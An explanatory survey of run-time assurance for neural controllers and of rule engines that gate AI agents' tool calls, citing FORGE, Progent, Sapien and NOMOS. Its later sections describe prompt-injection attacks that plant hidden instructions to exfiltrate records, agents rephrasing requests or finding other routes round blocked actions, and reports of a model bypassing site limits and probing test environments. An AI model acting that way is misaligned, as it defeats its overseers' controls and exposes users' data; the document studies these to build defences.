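A backup controller should take over while it can still bring the system to safety, and preferably not much earlier. Finding that moment is the central problem of run-time assurance, a family of designs used mostly for moving machines. A neural network controls the machine, a monitor predicts where its commands would lead, and a simpler controller that engineers trust takes over before recovery becomes impossible. Simplex is one such design. Shields are closely related, but a run-time assurance monitor only has to check whether one particular escape, such as braking, would still work, so it often does not need a full calculation of the safe set.

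*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes the mechanism as a function that takes the machine's state and the network's command and outputs the command the machine executes. That command must keep the machine safe and, as far as safety allows, stay close to the network's. As in the original Simplex, the guarantee holds for any network, though Hobbs and colleagues still want some confidence in the network itself and see the mechanism as an addition to it.

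The airline's agent rarely faces the same time pressure as a car, which keeps moving while the monitor decides. If a program refuses a cancellation, the booking stays as it was and a clerk can handle the request later.

### The last moment to brake

Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle, and its brakes can slow it by 5 m/s². Its stopping distance is v²/(2a) = 400/10 = 40 metres. If the monitor decides only every half second, the car covers another 10 metres before the next decision. The backup must therefore brake whenever

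d < v²/(2a) + v × Δt

where d is the distance to the obstacle, v the speed, a the braking and Δt the time between decisions. Here the threshold is 50 metres. At 51 metres the network can keep control, because the next decision comes at 41 metres and the car then stops with a metre to spare.

An engineer who forgot the half second would set the threshold at 40 metres. The network would then keep control at 41 metres, the backup would start braking at 31 metres, and the car would hit the obstacle at about 34 km/h.

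Fifty metres is enough only if the car holds its speed until the next decision. If the network accelerates the car at 2 m/s² during that half second, the car needs about 54 metres. If the car holds its speed but a wet road halves its braking, it needs 90 metres. A monitor that must always hand over in time has to be designed for the worst acceleration and the worst road it might meet.

A generous threshold, say 150 metres, would make the backup brake almost constantly in a city, where there is nearly always something within that distance. The car would rarely benefit from the network's skill. These false blocks are also dangerous on a road, because a car that brakes hard for no reason may be hit from behind. More frequent decisions allow the backup to take over later without extra risk. At ten decisions a second, the allowance for the delay falls from 10 metres to 2.

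### Switching or correcting

With a switch, the network has full control of the car at 51 metres and none at 49. A control barrier function allows a more gradual intervention. It is a formula h that gives every state of the machine a number, which is positive inside a safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside. At each moment, software solves the problem

u_act = argmin ‖u − u_des‖², over all u in U for which dh/dt + γh ≥ 0

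Here u_des is the network's command, u_act is the command the machine executes, and U is the set of commands it can physically carry out. The rate dh/dt depends on the command u, and γ is a positive number the engineers choose. The condition lets h shrink, but ever more slowly as it nears zero, so the machine can approach the edge of the safe set without crossing it. This is the same projection some networks have as a final layer, except that the permitted set changes with the machine's position and speed.

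For the car, h can be the spare stopping distance, d − v²/10. With γ equal to 1 per second and a speed of 20 m/s, the condition simplifies to

acceleration ≤ −5 + h/4

At 60 metres, the car may hold its speed but not increase it. If it is still travelling at 20 m/s at 50 metres, it must decelerate at 2.5 m/s² or more, and at 40 metres it must brake fully. If the network is already braking at 3 m/s² at 50 metres, the software changes nothing. The correction starts earlier than the switch would, but it is gentler and leaves the network in partial control.

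Finding a suitable h is much harder for an aircraft than for a car on a straight road. The formula also assumes continuous correction, so a computer that updates the command at intervals needs an extra margin. Sometimes no available command may satisfy the condition. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, warn that this can happen during operation and make the method unsafe (CPS are cyber-physical systems, machines under computer control). If a pedestrian steps out 30 metres ahead, h is −10 and the condition requires braking of 7.5 m/s², which is more than the car can manage. A switch to the backup controller would also come too late, but it would at least apply full brakes, whereas a correcting filter needs a separate instruction for that case.

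### Giving control back

Once the backup has stopped the car, the system needs a way to decide when the network may drive again. In early versions of Simplex, a controller that issued a dangerous command stayed off until someone re-enabled it. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) added a way to return control to the network automatically and to retrain it while the backup is in control.

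They tested both on a simulated rover that had to reach a target among 12 round obstacles. The rover's top speed was 0.8 m/s, from which it could stop in 0.2 metres. The researchers required another 0.2 metres of clearance and 0.01 metres for gaps between the sensors. When the rover was at top speed, the backup therefore took over if the network's next command would bring an obstacle within 0.41 metres. The backup braked to a halt, turned the rover to a randomly chosen safe direction and drove on. The network got control back only when the nearest obstacle was at least 0.81 metres away, which left room for five more steps at top speed.

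The gap between the two distances stops control from switching rapidly back and forth. It doesn't affect safety, because the monitor still checks every command after the network regains control. For other machines, Phan and colleagues simulate the network's next few steps and return control if none of them would trigger another takeover. In *On Using Real-Time Reachability for the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning Controllers*, Musau, Hamilton and colleagues instead require the network to issue safe commands for 25 control periods in a row, or 1.25 seconds, before it can drive their one-tenth-scale racing car again.

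While the backup drives, Phan and colleagues' network continues to output commands that the rover does not execute. Software simulates each one for a single step, penalises those that would have triggered a takeover, and adjusts the weights. In 10,000 runs the backup took over in 456, which provided about 71,000 updates. The researchers then tested the network without any backup from 1,000 starting points:

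| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Issued a dangerous command | 100 | 8 |
| Ran out of time | 35 | 22 |
| Reached the target | 865 | 970 |

Three million further steps of ordinary training helped less than these 71,000 updates, probably because the updates concentrated on places where the network was getting into trouble. The obstacles stayed in the same positions throughout, so the figures are weak evidence of how the rover would do on unfamiliar ground. Eight dangerous commands in 1,000 runs are also a good reason to keep the backup.

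A second test simulated an artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. No controller can remove insulin from the body, so the backup can only turn off the pump. The researchers deliberately undertrained the network. The backup stepped in during 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. Its guarantee covers only low blood sugar, the more urgent danger. Blood sugar can still rise too high with the pump off, and a backup like this one cannot prevent that.

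Phan and colleagues also tested ways to train a network alongside an overseer, using two learning algorithms to teach networks to balance a pendulum. When the overseer replaced each dangerous command and the network learned from the replacement, every trained network issued a dangerous command in all 1,000 test runs. When networks were instead penalised for their own dangerous commands, they issued none in testing. If training never exposes a network to the consequences of its mistakes, it has little chance to unlearn them. The result weakens the case for crediting the action a shield chose, at least when the network will later run without the shield.

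### A backup that nobody has verified

All of these designs need a backup that engineers have proved safe in advance. That is easy for brakes but not for a group of aircraft on crossing paths, where the best available backup may itself be a neural network. Black-Box Simplex, the design by Mehmood and colleagues, drops the requirement. It checks each of the backup's plans just before relying on it:

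1. The main controller outputs its next command.
2. The backup adds the commands that would follow if it then had to bring the system to safety.
3. A checker simulates the whole plan. If the plan stays safe indefinitely, the checker stores it in place of the old one.
4. The system executes the first command of the stored plan and removes it from the plan.

In the car, a plan might be "half a second of the network's command, then full brakes". At 51 metres the plan passes because it needs 50. At 41 metres a new plan of the same kind fails, so the car carries out the rest of the old one and brakes. Safety follows by induction, because the system starts with a safe plan and replaces it only with another safe plan. This holds even if the main controller or the backup is faulty or crashes.

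A checker that rejected every new plan would also satisfy this proof, but the car would never move. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove a second result, called transparency. The main controller stays in charge throughout if its commands always leave a way to reach safety, the backup always finds such a way when there is one, and the checker accepts every safe plan. Real backups and checkers will not fully meet these conditions, so the backup will take over more often than necessary.

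In simulations, F-16 fighters flew across a circle towards one another. The backup used neural networks derived from ACAS Xu, a drone collision-avoidance system designed for encounters between two aircraft. With three aircraft, two came within 175 feet of each other when the networks worked alone. Adding the checker, which enforced a minimum separation of 1,500 feet, raised the closest approach to 1,602 feet. With fifteen aircraft, the networks alone caused a collision, while the checked system kept the aircraft at least 1,500.5 feet apart. The checker also made fewer unnecessary changes to flight paths. In a four-aircraft test that both systems flew safely, the networks alone sent the aircraft on long detours that kept them 5,342 feet apart, while the checked system flew them on nearly straight paths that came within 1,600 feet of each other.

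The proof of safety now depends on the checker, which needs an accurate world model just as a shield does. The checker can account for uncertainty by simulating a range of positions and disturbances, which took about two milliseconds for seven simple robots. Aircraft are far more complicated. On a laptop, the simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft. If the laptop simulated fifteen one after another, it would run less than four times faster than real time, so it could look only about seven seconds ahead in the two seconds between decisions. Running out of time isn't dangerous, because the aircraft follow the stored plan, but they make less progress.

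Every plan must also end in a state that is safe to stay in. A car can stop at the roadside and a drone can land. The F-16s began with a plan to fly in circles that never cross, which is safe only until the fuel runs out.

### In the air and on the taxiway

Run-time assurance has already saved a pilot's life, although the main controller in that case was a person. Hobbs, who works for the US Air Force, and colleagues describe how a student flying an F-16 over Arizona in May 2016 passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A recorded voice warned of the altitude, and the instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed three times for the student to recover. At about the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered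 less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The Air Force had installed the system less than two years earlier. It intervened after the recorded voice and the instructor had both begun their warnings. Taking over this late suits a fighter pilot, who may fly low on purpose, but it requires a recovery manoeuvre that works almost every time. We can't tell from one rescue how often the system acts too late or unnecessarily.

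*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a system from Collins Aerospace, a maker of aircraft equipment, in which a neural network steers an aircraft. The network uses camera images to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centreline of a runway or taxiway. Conventional software makes the same estimate from three other sources: satellite navigation, a program that detects the painted line, and motion sensors. A selector uses whichever of the three currently has the smallest expected error. Another program uses that estimate to choose one of three commands: normal, slow or halt.

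Stopping on a runway is itself hazardous, so the system should not stop the aircraft for every doubtful reading. The "slow" command lets it act early without stopping. Driving slowly shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates. Another monitor compares the camera image with the network's training data, which helps the system decide when it can resume normal speed.

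The engineers used badly trained networks to provoke failures. One network that had seen only morning images had to steer at four in the afternoon, and another that had seen only afternoon images had to steer at noon. In both demonstrations the monitor intervened and kept the aircraft safe. Cofer does not report the number of runs or the rate of unnecessary halts, so the demonstrations show that the mechanism works but not how reliably.

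Cofer also asks whether engineers can build monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the network. Using satellite navigation to check the network makes sense when checking takes less precision than steering, since otherwise satellite navigation might be able to steer the aircraft itself. For example, a position estimate that is two metres off is accurate enough to keep an aircraft on a wide runway, but not to follow the centreline.

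### Two driving systems in one car

The most prominent current example is a driver-assistance system that the chipmaker NVIDIA supplies to Mercedes-Benz. It runs two sets of driving software in parallel. One is an end-to-end model, a network that turns camera images directly into a planned path. The other is a "classical" stack, with separate components for tasks such as object detection and planning. According to La Rocco's *MB.Drive Assist Pro in Berlin*, the system had launched in China and North America by October 2026, with Stuttgart and Munich due at the end of the year. The driver still has to supervise it.

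Xinzhou Wu, who runs NVIDIA's automotive business, said in The Verge's *Even Nvidia’s head of automotive fights with Nvidia for compute* (2026) that the classical stack runs in the car and checks the model's path at every frame. Ralf Herrtwich, a senior director at NVIDIA, told the industry newsletter DVN (2026) that the classical stack always drives correctly but not always comfortably. It therefore acts as a "safety filter", checking paths that it would never have generated itself.

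Jensen Huang, the chief executive, described a slightly different design in a January 2026 speech, transcribed in Rev's *NVIDIA at CES 2026* (2026). A "policy and safety evaluator" decides whether the system can handle the situation with confidence. If it can, the model drives, and if not, the classical stack does. This evaluator chooses which system drives, whereas Wu and Herrtwich describe a test of each path. A car could use both. A path test can catch a mistake that the model makes with full confidence, but a confidence evaluator may miss it, particularly if it relies on the model's own confidence estimate.

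None of these accounts specifies the conditions a path must meet, whose confidence the evaluator measures, how long the classical stack keeps control, or what happens if neither stack has a safe path. Herrtwich assumed that the filter stops perhaps 2 percent, falling to 0.2 percent after a few more versions, but it is unclear what these percentages refer to. If the car checks ten paths a second and 2 percent of them fail, the filter acts about 12 times a minute. If the figure refers to journeys, it acts on one in fifty. There are also no figures for misses or false blocks, so outsiders cannot tell whether the filter switches too late or too early.

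The second stack took six or seven years to build, according to Huang. It is a full driving system, much larger than the small, simple checker that security engineers recommend.

### What the standards ask for

Commercial aviation sets the hardest target. Hobbs and colleagues write that designers must address any dangerous failure likely to occur more than once in a billion flight hours. Testing alone cannot establish such a low rate, because 95 percent confidence would take about three billion hours without a failure. Dividing the system into a network and a monitor with a backup controller makes the target more realistic. If the network issues a dangerous command once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor and backup fail to handle one such command in a million, the combined rate is one failure in a billion hours. Multiplying the rates is valid only if the failures are independent, which they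 would not be if a faulty sensor misled both the network and the monitor.

DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, requires evidence that a program does what its requirements specify and nothing else. Engineers normally trace each piece of code to a requirement and check that their tests have exercised it. Cofer points out that this is impossible for a neural network, because nothing in its code corresponds to a particular intention. With the run-time design, engineers instead provide the required evidence for the monitor, the switch and the backup, which are ordinary programs. The network may still behave unexpectedly, but this should not affect safety.

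ASTM F3269, a drone standard first issued in 2017, takes this approach. It describes how to keep an aircraft's behaviour within bounds at run time when the aircraft contains "complex functions", which include neural networks. According to Cofer, its developers hoped the US aviation regulator would accept the monitors as sufficient, so that a manufacturer could improve the complex function without recertifying the whole aircraft.

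For cars, ISO 26262 deals with faults, such as a broken chip or a software error. According to NVIDIA's *Autonomous Vehicles Safety Report*, this means that a driver-assistance system must detect the failure and return control to the driver. A system that drives without constant supervision must keep operating safely until it reaches a "minimal-risk condition", such as a stop at the roadside. The Mercedes system is in the first group, so its last backup is a driver who may not have touched the wheel for half an hour.

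A network can also miss a pedestrian when nothing is broken. ISO 21448 covers such hazards, and designers who follow it have to show that these hazards are rare enough. Among the newer standards specific to AI, ISO/PAS 8800 applies to road vehicles and ISO/IEC TR 5469 applies to safety functions generally. In mid-2026 NVIDIA, which leads some of the standards work, still described TS 22440, the successor to TR 5469, as "emerging".

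## How do rule engines decide which actions an AI agent may take?

A rule engine checks each tool call against a set of symbolic rules before the call runs, then allows or blocks it. Unlike a shield or a backup controller, it rarely has to predict the future, because most business rules concern existing facts, such as when a customer bought a ticket and what they agreed to. The harder job is collecting those facts from sources the model cannot alter.

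### One refund request at the gate

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, built a gate called FORGE and wrote several dozen rules for the simulated airline. Suppose a customer wants to cancel booking K7Q2MX, an uninsured basic economy ticket bought last week, because of a change of plan. The request passes through FORGE as follows:

1. The agent looks up the booking, and FORGE records the call and its result.
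2. The agent asks the customer to confirm and the customer says yes. FORGE records these messages too.
3. The agent writes a call to cancel K7Q2MX. Code wrapped around the airline's tools holds the call before it reaches the database.
4. FORGE assembles the relevant facts: the tool and its arguments, the identity the agent is acting under, and the recorded events that led up to the call.
5. The rule engine works out what follows from the facts and the rules.
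6. If a rule forbids the call, FORGE blocks it and sends the agent the reason. Otherwise the call runs, and FORGE records the result.

The rule that matters here can be written in plain logical form, where r is the booking:

```
deny(cancel r)  if  not allowed(r)

allowed(r)      if  business(r)
                or  airline_cancelled(r)
                or  booked_within_24h(r)
                or  (insured(r) and covered_reason(r))
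```

For K7Q2MX, all four conditions are false, so "allowed" is false and the gate blocks the cancellation. If the same customer's other booking, K7Q9TB, is in business class, the first condition is true and this rule does not block its cancellation. A separate rule would still block it if the customer had already flown part of the trip, because in FORGE one denial overrides any number of permissions.

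FORGE's rules are in Datalog, a logic language designed for querying databases. With a finite set of facts, Datalog always finishes and gives the same answer, so no call is left undecided. The check is also fast, with a median time at the gate of 0.19 milliseconds when 32 agents were running at once.

Datalog treats any fact that it cannot find or derive as false. If the engine has no details for a booking, none of the four conditions holds and the rule above blocks the cancellation. But if a flight record is missing, the engine treats the customer as not having flown, so the rule about flown trips can wrongly allow a cancellation. The airline policy reduces this risk by requiring the agent to retrieve the booking first.

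### Calls, sequences and influence

The simplest rules, such as the airline's limit of five passengers per booking, cover only a tool's name and arguments. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) builds a gate from such rules. For example, a rule could let an agent send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, but only to a user called alice. The gate blocks any call that matches no rule.

A rule that checks each call separately cannot require an agent to look up a booking before cancelling it, because the cancellation call is the same whether or not the lookup happened. The rule must cover the sequence of calls. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) expresses such rules as regular expressions, a standard notation for patterns in sequences. The pattern `lookup . cancel` permits a cancellation only after a lookup. The system can also store the result of one call and compare the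 arguments of later calls with it. For example, if a user asks an agent to pay an invoice from a company called Acme, the agent must first list the invoices. It can then pay only Acme, and only an amount that appears on an Acme invoice.

Some calls are dangerous because of what influenced them, and the order of events isn't enough to determine that. Suppose the airline's agent can read customers' attachments and send email, and one attachment contains hidden instructions to send passenger records to an outside address, an attack called prompt injection. Reading attachments, looking up records and sending email are all part of the agent's job, so the gate needs information showing that both the hidden instructions and the records influenced this email.

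FORGE tracks this with a graph of events. Every message, tool call and result is a point in the graph, with an arrow to each later event that it may have influenced. Two rules then trace the influence of untrusted text:

```
tainted(e)  if  e came from an untrusted source
tainted(e)  if  e depends on d, and tainted(d)
```

The engine applies the second rule repeatedly, so the label spreads with the text from the attachment to the agent's notes, then to a draft and then to the email. A similar pair of rules labels and traces secret data. The gate blocks any email that carries both labels and is addressed to an outside recipient.

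Palumbo and colleagues tried this on an agent running GPT-4.1-mini. When only a prompt told the agent not to leak data, it sent top-secret merger plans to the attacker in all five runs. With the rules in force, no attack succeeded in five runs. The agent completed the legitimate task in all ten. Five runs per condition are very few, but the mechanism doesn't depend on how the model reacts to the hidden text.

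The same graph can trace approvals. In a drug-safety system with five agents, the rules allowed an agent to query a US government database only after a supervisor had approved that agent session. Over 15 runs, the agents made 40 unauthorised queries without this check and none with it. The final answers were correct in all 15 runs either way. The check increased the average run time from 59 to 67 seconds, because blocked agents had to get approval and try again.

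The graph's weak point is the model, because nobody can reliably trace which sentence in a model's context led to which word of its output. FORGE therefore assumes that every message in the context influenced everything the model wrote next. After one untrusted attachment, all of the agent's later output counts as tainted. This assumption keeps FORGE from missing untrusted influence, but it also makes FORGE block some safe actions.

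### Effects on violations and on completed work

Agents completed more airline tasks correctly with the gate. Palumbo and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro four times each on 50 tasks from τ²-Bench, a later version of the airline simulation. Every run included the written policy in the agent's prompt. With the gate, average success rose from 74.7 to 81.5 percent, and the share of tasks that succeeded in all four runs rose from 58.0 to 67.3 percent.

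The gate blocked 93 calls in 68 of the 600 runs. Of the blocked calls, 42 involved cancellations that the policy did not allow, and 22 would have added bags that the customer had not asked for. Essentially all the improvement came from the 33 combinations of task and model in which the gate blocked at least one call, where success rose from 39 to 70 percent. Gemini's overall score fell from 82.5 to 81.0 percent, but the drop came from tasks where the gate blocked nothing, so it was probably chance. In a similar simulation of an online shop, the gate blocked 153 calls and average success rose from 86.3 to 87.4 percent.

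ToolGuard, by contrast, reduced the number of airline changes that Claude completed reliably. The two tests used different models, but one likely reason for the difference is that FORGE's rules can also use the conversation and earlier lookups.

Results vary more when tests include an attacker. AgentDojo has 97 office, banking, travel and chat tasks, which researchers combine with attackers' goals to make 949 attack cases. ASB also tests attacks on agents. Tiffany and colleagues wrote 212 attacks for Toolathlon, which has 108 longer tasks in realistic software.

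| Gate and benchmark | Baseline | Attacks, before and after | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FORGE, AgentDojo | User's request repeated after tool results | 14.1% → 0.9% succeeded | 83.7% → 62.5% |
| Progent, AgentDojo | Agent without Progent | 39.9% → 1.0% succeeded | Reported as maintained |
| Progent, ASB | Agent without Progent | 70.3% → 3.9% succeeded | Reported as maintained |
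| Sapien, AgentDojo | No policy | 100% → 5–7% possible | 1 to 5 fewer out of 97 |
| Sapien, Toolathlon | No policy | 100% → 35% possible | Within 4% of the baseline |

Sapien's attack figures come from a harsher test. Tiffany and colleagues assumed that the attacker completely controlled the agent, and asked whether any sequence of calls the policy permitted would achieve the attacker's goal. For comparison, they generated a plain list of permitted tools for each task. On AgentDojo, the list ruled out 83 to 87 percent of the attacks, while Sapien ruled out 93 to 95 percent. On Toolathlon, where the attacks misuse tools that the task needs, the list ruled out only 32 percent and Sapien ruled out 65 percent.

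FORGE's loss of 21 percentage points on AgentDojo is large, but a stricter policy lost even more. When the gate refused every consequential call once untrusted text had entered the context, successful attacks fell to 0.6 percent, but the agent completed only 33.2 percent of legitimate tasks. The policy in the table instead checks whether the user asked for the action and where its target came from. The agent could therefore keep working after reading an untrusted document, and it completed 29 percentage points more of the legitimate tasks.

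Sapien's main drawback is that tasks take longer. On Toolathlon, the average task took 679 seconds with Sapien and 548 without a policy. On AgentDojo's short tasks, writing the policy took about two thirds of the total time.

### Facts from tools, not from the model

A rule engine can apply a rule correctly and still reach the wrong decision if the model supplies the facts. If the gate relied on a cabin class argument in the cancellation tool, for example, the model could get any refund approved by writing "business". The gate can prevent this by taking the cabin class from the recorded result of the lookup instead.

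Palumbo and colleagues applied this principle to a coding agent, which could publish its code only after security scanners had checked every recent edit. The system required a pass in the scanners' own output, so the agent could not publish code by claiming that it had passed.

Checking an agent's plans against real data may matter more than checking them against rules. In *Graph-Symbolic Policy Enforcement and Control (G-SPEC)*, Vijay and Ethiraj (2025) tested an agent that managed a simulated mobile network with 450 nodes. Their system checked the agent's plans against a map of the network and a set of rules. It recorded no safety violations and resolved 94.1 percent of problems, compared with 82.4 percent for the baseline. The map check accounted for 68 percent of the safety gains and the rules for 24 percent. Language models sometimes invent parts of a network, and a rule about a device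 is of little use if the device doesn't exist.

A genuine tool result shows only what the tool returned. If a user asks for a reply to Bob and the inbox contains an email from an attacker also named Bob, a rule that permits replies to Bob will permit a reply to either one.

Facts from a conversation are even harder for a rule engine to handle. FORGE's airline policy accepts a customer's confirmation from anywhere earlier in the conversation that led to the call, and doesn't tie it to a particular booking. A customer who agrees to cancel one trip therefore also satisfies the confirmation rule for another. The shop policy is stricter on this point, because an earlier confirmation carries over only if it belongs to the same order and the agent's proposal matches the call.

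### The user's request or the organisation's rules

An airline can write its agent's rules in advance because the agent has one job. A personal assistant's job changes with each request. Tiffany and colleagues give the example of a tool that sends money. The assistant should use it if the user asks for a refund to "the person who sent me money last week", but using it would be theft if the user asked only for a summary of the inbox. Sapien and Progent therefore have a language model write a new policy for each task, based on the user's request.

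That model can also make mistakes or follow hidden instructions. Sapien limits this danger by showing it only the request and the tools' documentation, so an attacker's email cannot influence the policy. For a request such as "do the tasks on my to-do list", however, Sapien leaves a gap in the policy and fills it after the agent has fetched the list, so anyone who can edit the list can influence the policy.

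Progent revises its policy as the task proceeds, and the model that proposes the revisions reads tool results, which may contain hidden instructions. Progent uses an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together, to check whether the new policy would permit any call that the old one blocked. If there is no such call, the revision only narrows the agent's permissions and takes effect automatically. Otherwise, it needs approval.

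In an example from Progent, a user asks an agent to carry out the instructions in an email from Alice. The first policy permits only a search for that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted on Slack, so Progent requests approval for the extra tools. Once the agent finds the user's Slack name, Progent automatically narrows the policy so that the agent can send Slack messages only to that name. One of the recent messages contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. If this instruction leads the model to propose a policy that allows sending email, the solver flags the proposal and the approver can refuse it.

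On AgentDojo, only 6 percent of revisions needed approval, so a human approver would have little work. But the approver still has to distinguish a permission the task needs from one an attacker wants. Progent can also approve every request automatically, which would remove the protection.

Palumbo and colleagues object that a gate can exactly enforce a generated policy that isn't what the user meant. Tiffany and colleagues acknowledge that generated rules can be too strict or too permissive. For example, a rule that looks for "London Luxury Hotel" can block a legitimate action because the database has "London Luxury". Rules fixed in advance give people time to inspect them and give auditors a stable standard, but translating an organisation's written policy into logic can also introduce errors. *PolicyLLM*, a system that enforces an organisation's rules on a model's outputs, keeps a tamper-evident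 log of every decision.

For the airline, policies from these two sources would protect different people. If a customer writes "cancel my ticket and refund me", a policy drawn from that request would permit the refund that the airline forbids. But the airline's own rules may not stop the agent from cancelling the wrong trip if the customer has several that qualify. It makes sense to require each call to satisfy both policies, and Progent can combine standing rules with rules it generates for a task.

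### What the gate cannot see or judge

A gate controls only the actions that pass through it. FORGE covers tool calls in several agent frameworks and web requests made through two common libraries. If the agent runs code that opens its own network connection, the action bypasses the gate.

The agent's replies to the user bypass it as well. One AgentDojo attack only tries to make the agent output a certain sentence, and this attack accounts for 36 percent of the attack cases in that benchmark that Sapien's policies failed to rule out.

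Broad tools cause a related problem. The effect of a call to `send_money` is clear from the recipient and the amount, but a tool that runs any Python program can do almost anything, so the gate would have to analyse the program to determine its effects. Tiffany and colleagues disabled such a tool on Toolathlon for every agent they tested, which meant giving up a few tasks that would have used it. The airline's tools are narrow enough to avoid this problem.

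Rules have difficulty with free text even when it passes through the gate. On each benchmark, more than 80 percent of the attacks that Sapien failed to rule out depended on the meaning of text. In one Toolathlon attack, the goal was to make an agent summarising interview feedback turn a rejection into a strong recommendation to hire. A rule can restrict which file the agent writes to, but it can't establish whether the summary is accurate, just as the airline's gate can't verify a reported illness. Sapien can use a language model to answer a narrow yes-or-no question about the text. An attacker may fool that model too, but its answer can only add a restriction, so the other rules still apply.

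### After a refusal

An agent usually keeps working after a refusal, and it often recovers. In the airline test, 52 of the 68 runs in which FORGE blocked a call still succeeded. On Toolathlon, agents resolved 84 percent of Sapien's blocks within one retry. They recovered less often on AgentDojo, where a permitted call followed only 17 of 54 blocked ones, and 11 of the 20 tasks with a block failed. Most of those blocks stopped the action that the task required, so the agent had no other way to finish.

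When a gate returns an explanation for blocking an action, the agent can use it to correct a mistake, but also to get round the rule. For example, after learning that a change of plan is not a covered reason, the agent or the customer can try again with "illness".

An agent may also look for another route to the same result. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases, some involving US government websites, in which its model Claude often worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic found minimal real-world impact and cut off live web access in its internal evaluations. Cutting off access removes the route itself, so nobody has to foresee each way around a rule.

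A system can also end the task instead of returning the refusal to the agent. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for aggressive attempts to probe or escape a test environment. When it flags one, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Ending the task stops the agent from trying again, but the classifier is a form of soft enforcement and can miss an attempt.

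Ending every airline conversation at the first refusal would have cut short the 52 runs that recovered. If a confirmation is missing, the gate should tell the agent, because the mistake is easy to fix. A clerk should review a second request to cancel the same booking for a different reason. A rule on sequences of calls can distinguish these cases, provided the gate records both the calls it refused and those it allowed.

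## Where do the rules come from, and how do they go wrong?

Most rules for AI agents start as sentences in a written policy. Experts or language models then translate these sentences into conditions that a program can check. The policy, the translation or the facts given to the program can contain errors, and the program enforces a rule strictly even when the rule is wrong.

For example, the airline's policy requires the agent to get an explicit yes before changing a booking. A program can't apply this rule until someone decides which tools change a booking, and whether one yes covers two changes that the agent announced together. In one set of simulated airline conversations in *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026), 66.3 percent of the agent's changes broke the policy if each change needed its own yes, but only 36.8 percent did if one yes could cover several.

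### Three ways to write the rules

Experts can write the rules by hand, but this is slow and they can still miss things. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) used an 88-rule policy for an agent that handles medical records. An earlier team had hand-coded only 23 of those rules. Yu, Kim and Choi wrote nine rules by hand for a simulated online shop, and an audit later found that the rules missed two kinds of violation: refunds to the wrong card and exchanges of an item for itself.

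A language model can translate a policy much faster, but it misses parts of it. In *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows*, Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to find the passages of the airline policy that apply to each tool. On average, 88 percent of the passages it picked were correct, but it found only 77 percent of the passages it should have. It did worse when the researchers added irrelevant policies to the document. The omissions are the bigger problem, because a missing passage is harder for a reviewer to notice than a wrong one.

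The third way is to have a model write the rules and a program verify them. Mondl and colleagues use a model to write rules in Cedar, an open-source policy language from Amazon. A program then rejects rules that contain syntax errors, contradict one another or have no effect, and a second model judges whether the rest match the policy's meaning. NOMOS uses no model for verification.

### How NOMOS compiles a policy

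NOMOS turns a written policy into rules for a gate on tool calls. It works in four passes, and only the second uses a language model:

1. PARSE splits the policy into clauses.
2. EXTRACT has a model propose rules for each clause. It runs five times.
3. RESOLVE checks each proposed rule against the list of tools, then repairs or rejects the defective ones. It also drops proposals that did not appear in most of the five runs.
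4. MATERIALIZE writes out the surviving rules, each with the policy sentence it came from, and a log of every repair and rejection.

For example, the sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" becomes a rule that blocks the flight-change tool when the booking's cabin is basic economy. The model must choose the condition from a fixed list. People write this list in advance, along with the code that tests each condition. The model can only propose rules of the form "block when", because in an earlier version it sometimes got a rule backwards and blocked the permitted case.

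### Rules that could never work

The shop's policy requires the agent to authenticate the customer at the start of the conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated. The blocked tools included the two lookups that perform the authentication, so the agent could never have authenticated a customer or used any tool.

RESOLVE detects the problem from a table of which tools can satisfy each condition. If T is the set of tools that a rule blocks and E is the set of tools that can satisfy its condition, the repaired rule blocks

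T′ = T ∖ E

which is every tool in T that is not in E. The agent can then look up the customer, but everything else stays blocked until it does.

Yu and colleagues counted five such structural defects among the rules that Gemma 4 26B, an open-weight model, proposed:

| Defect | Example | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks the tools that would satisfy it | Authentication rule that blocks the authentication lookups | 0 | 4 |
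| Requires confirmation for read-only tools | Customer's approval needed to check a flight's status | 5 | 0 |
| Reads information the tool doesn't take | Insurance rule on the flight-change tool | 8 | 1 |
| Has a condition that no tool can satisfy | Authentication rule where no tool authenticates | 5 | 0 |
| Applies to every tool without good reason | Compensation rule on all tools | 11 | 2 |
| Total | | 29 of 79 (37%) | 7 of 53 (13%) |

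RESOLVE rejected none of the proposed rules for naming tools that don't exist. After it merged duplicates and dropped rare proposals, ten airline rules and five retail rules remained.

To measure what the checks contribute, Yu and colleagues generated a separate pool of proposals and compiled it with all the checks turned off. Eight of the 14 resulting airline rules and three of the five retail rules could never have worked. Checking was still necessary with a more powerful model. One of its airline rules required authentication, which no airline tool performs, so the rule would have blocked every call.

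These checks show only that each rule can work by itself. Two rules can both pass and still cause a deadlock if each blocks the tool that would satisfy the other.

### Fewer violations, but also fewer changes

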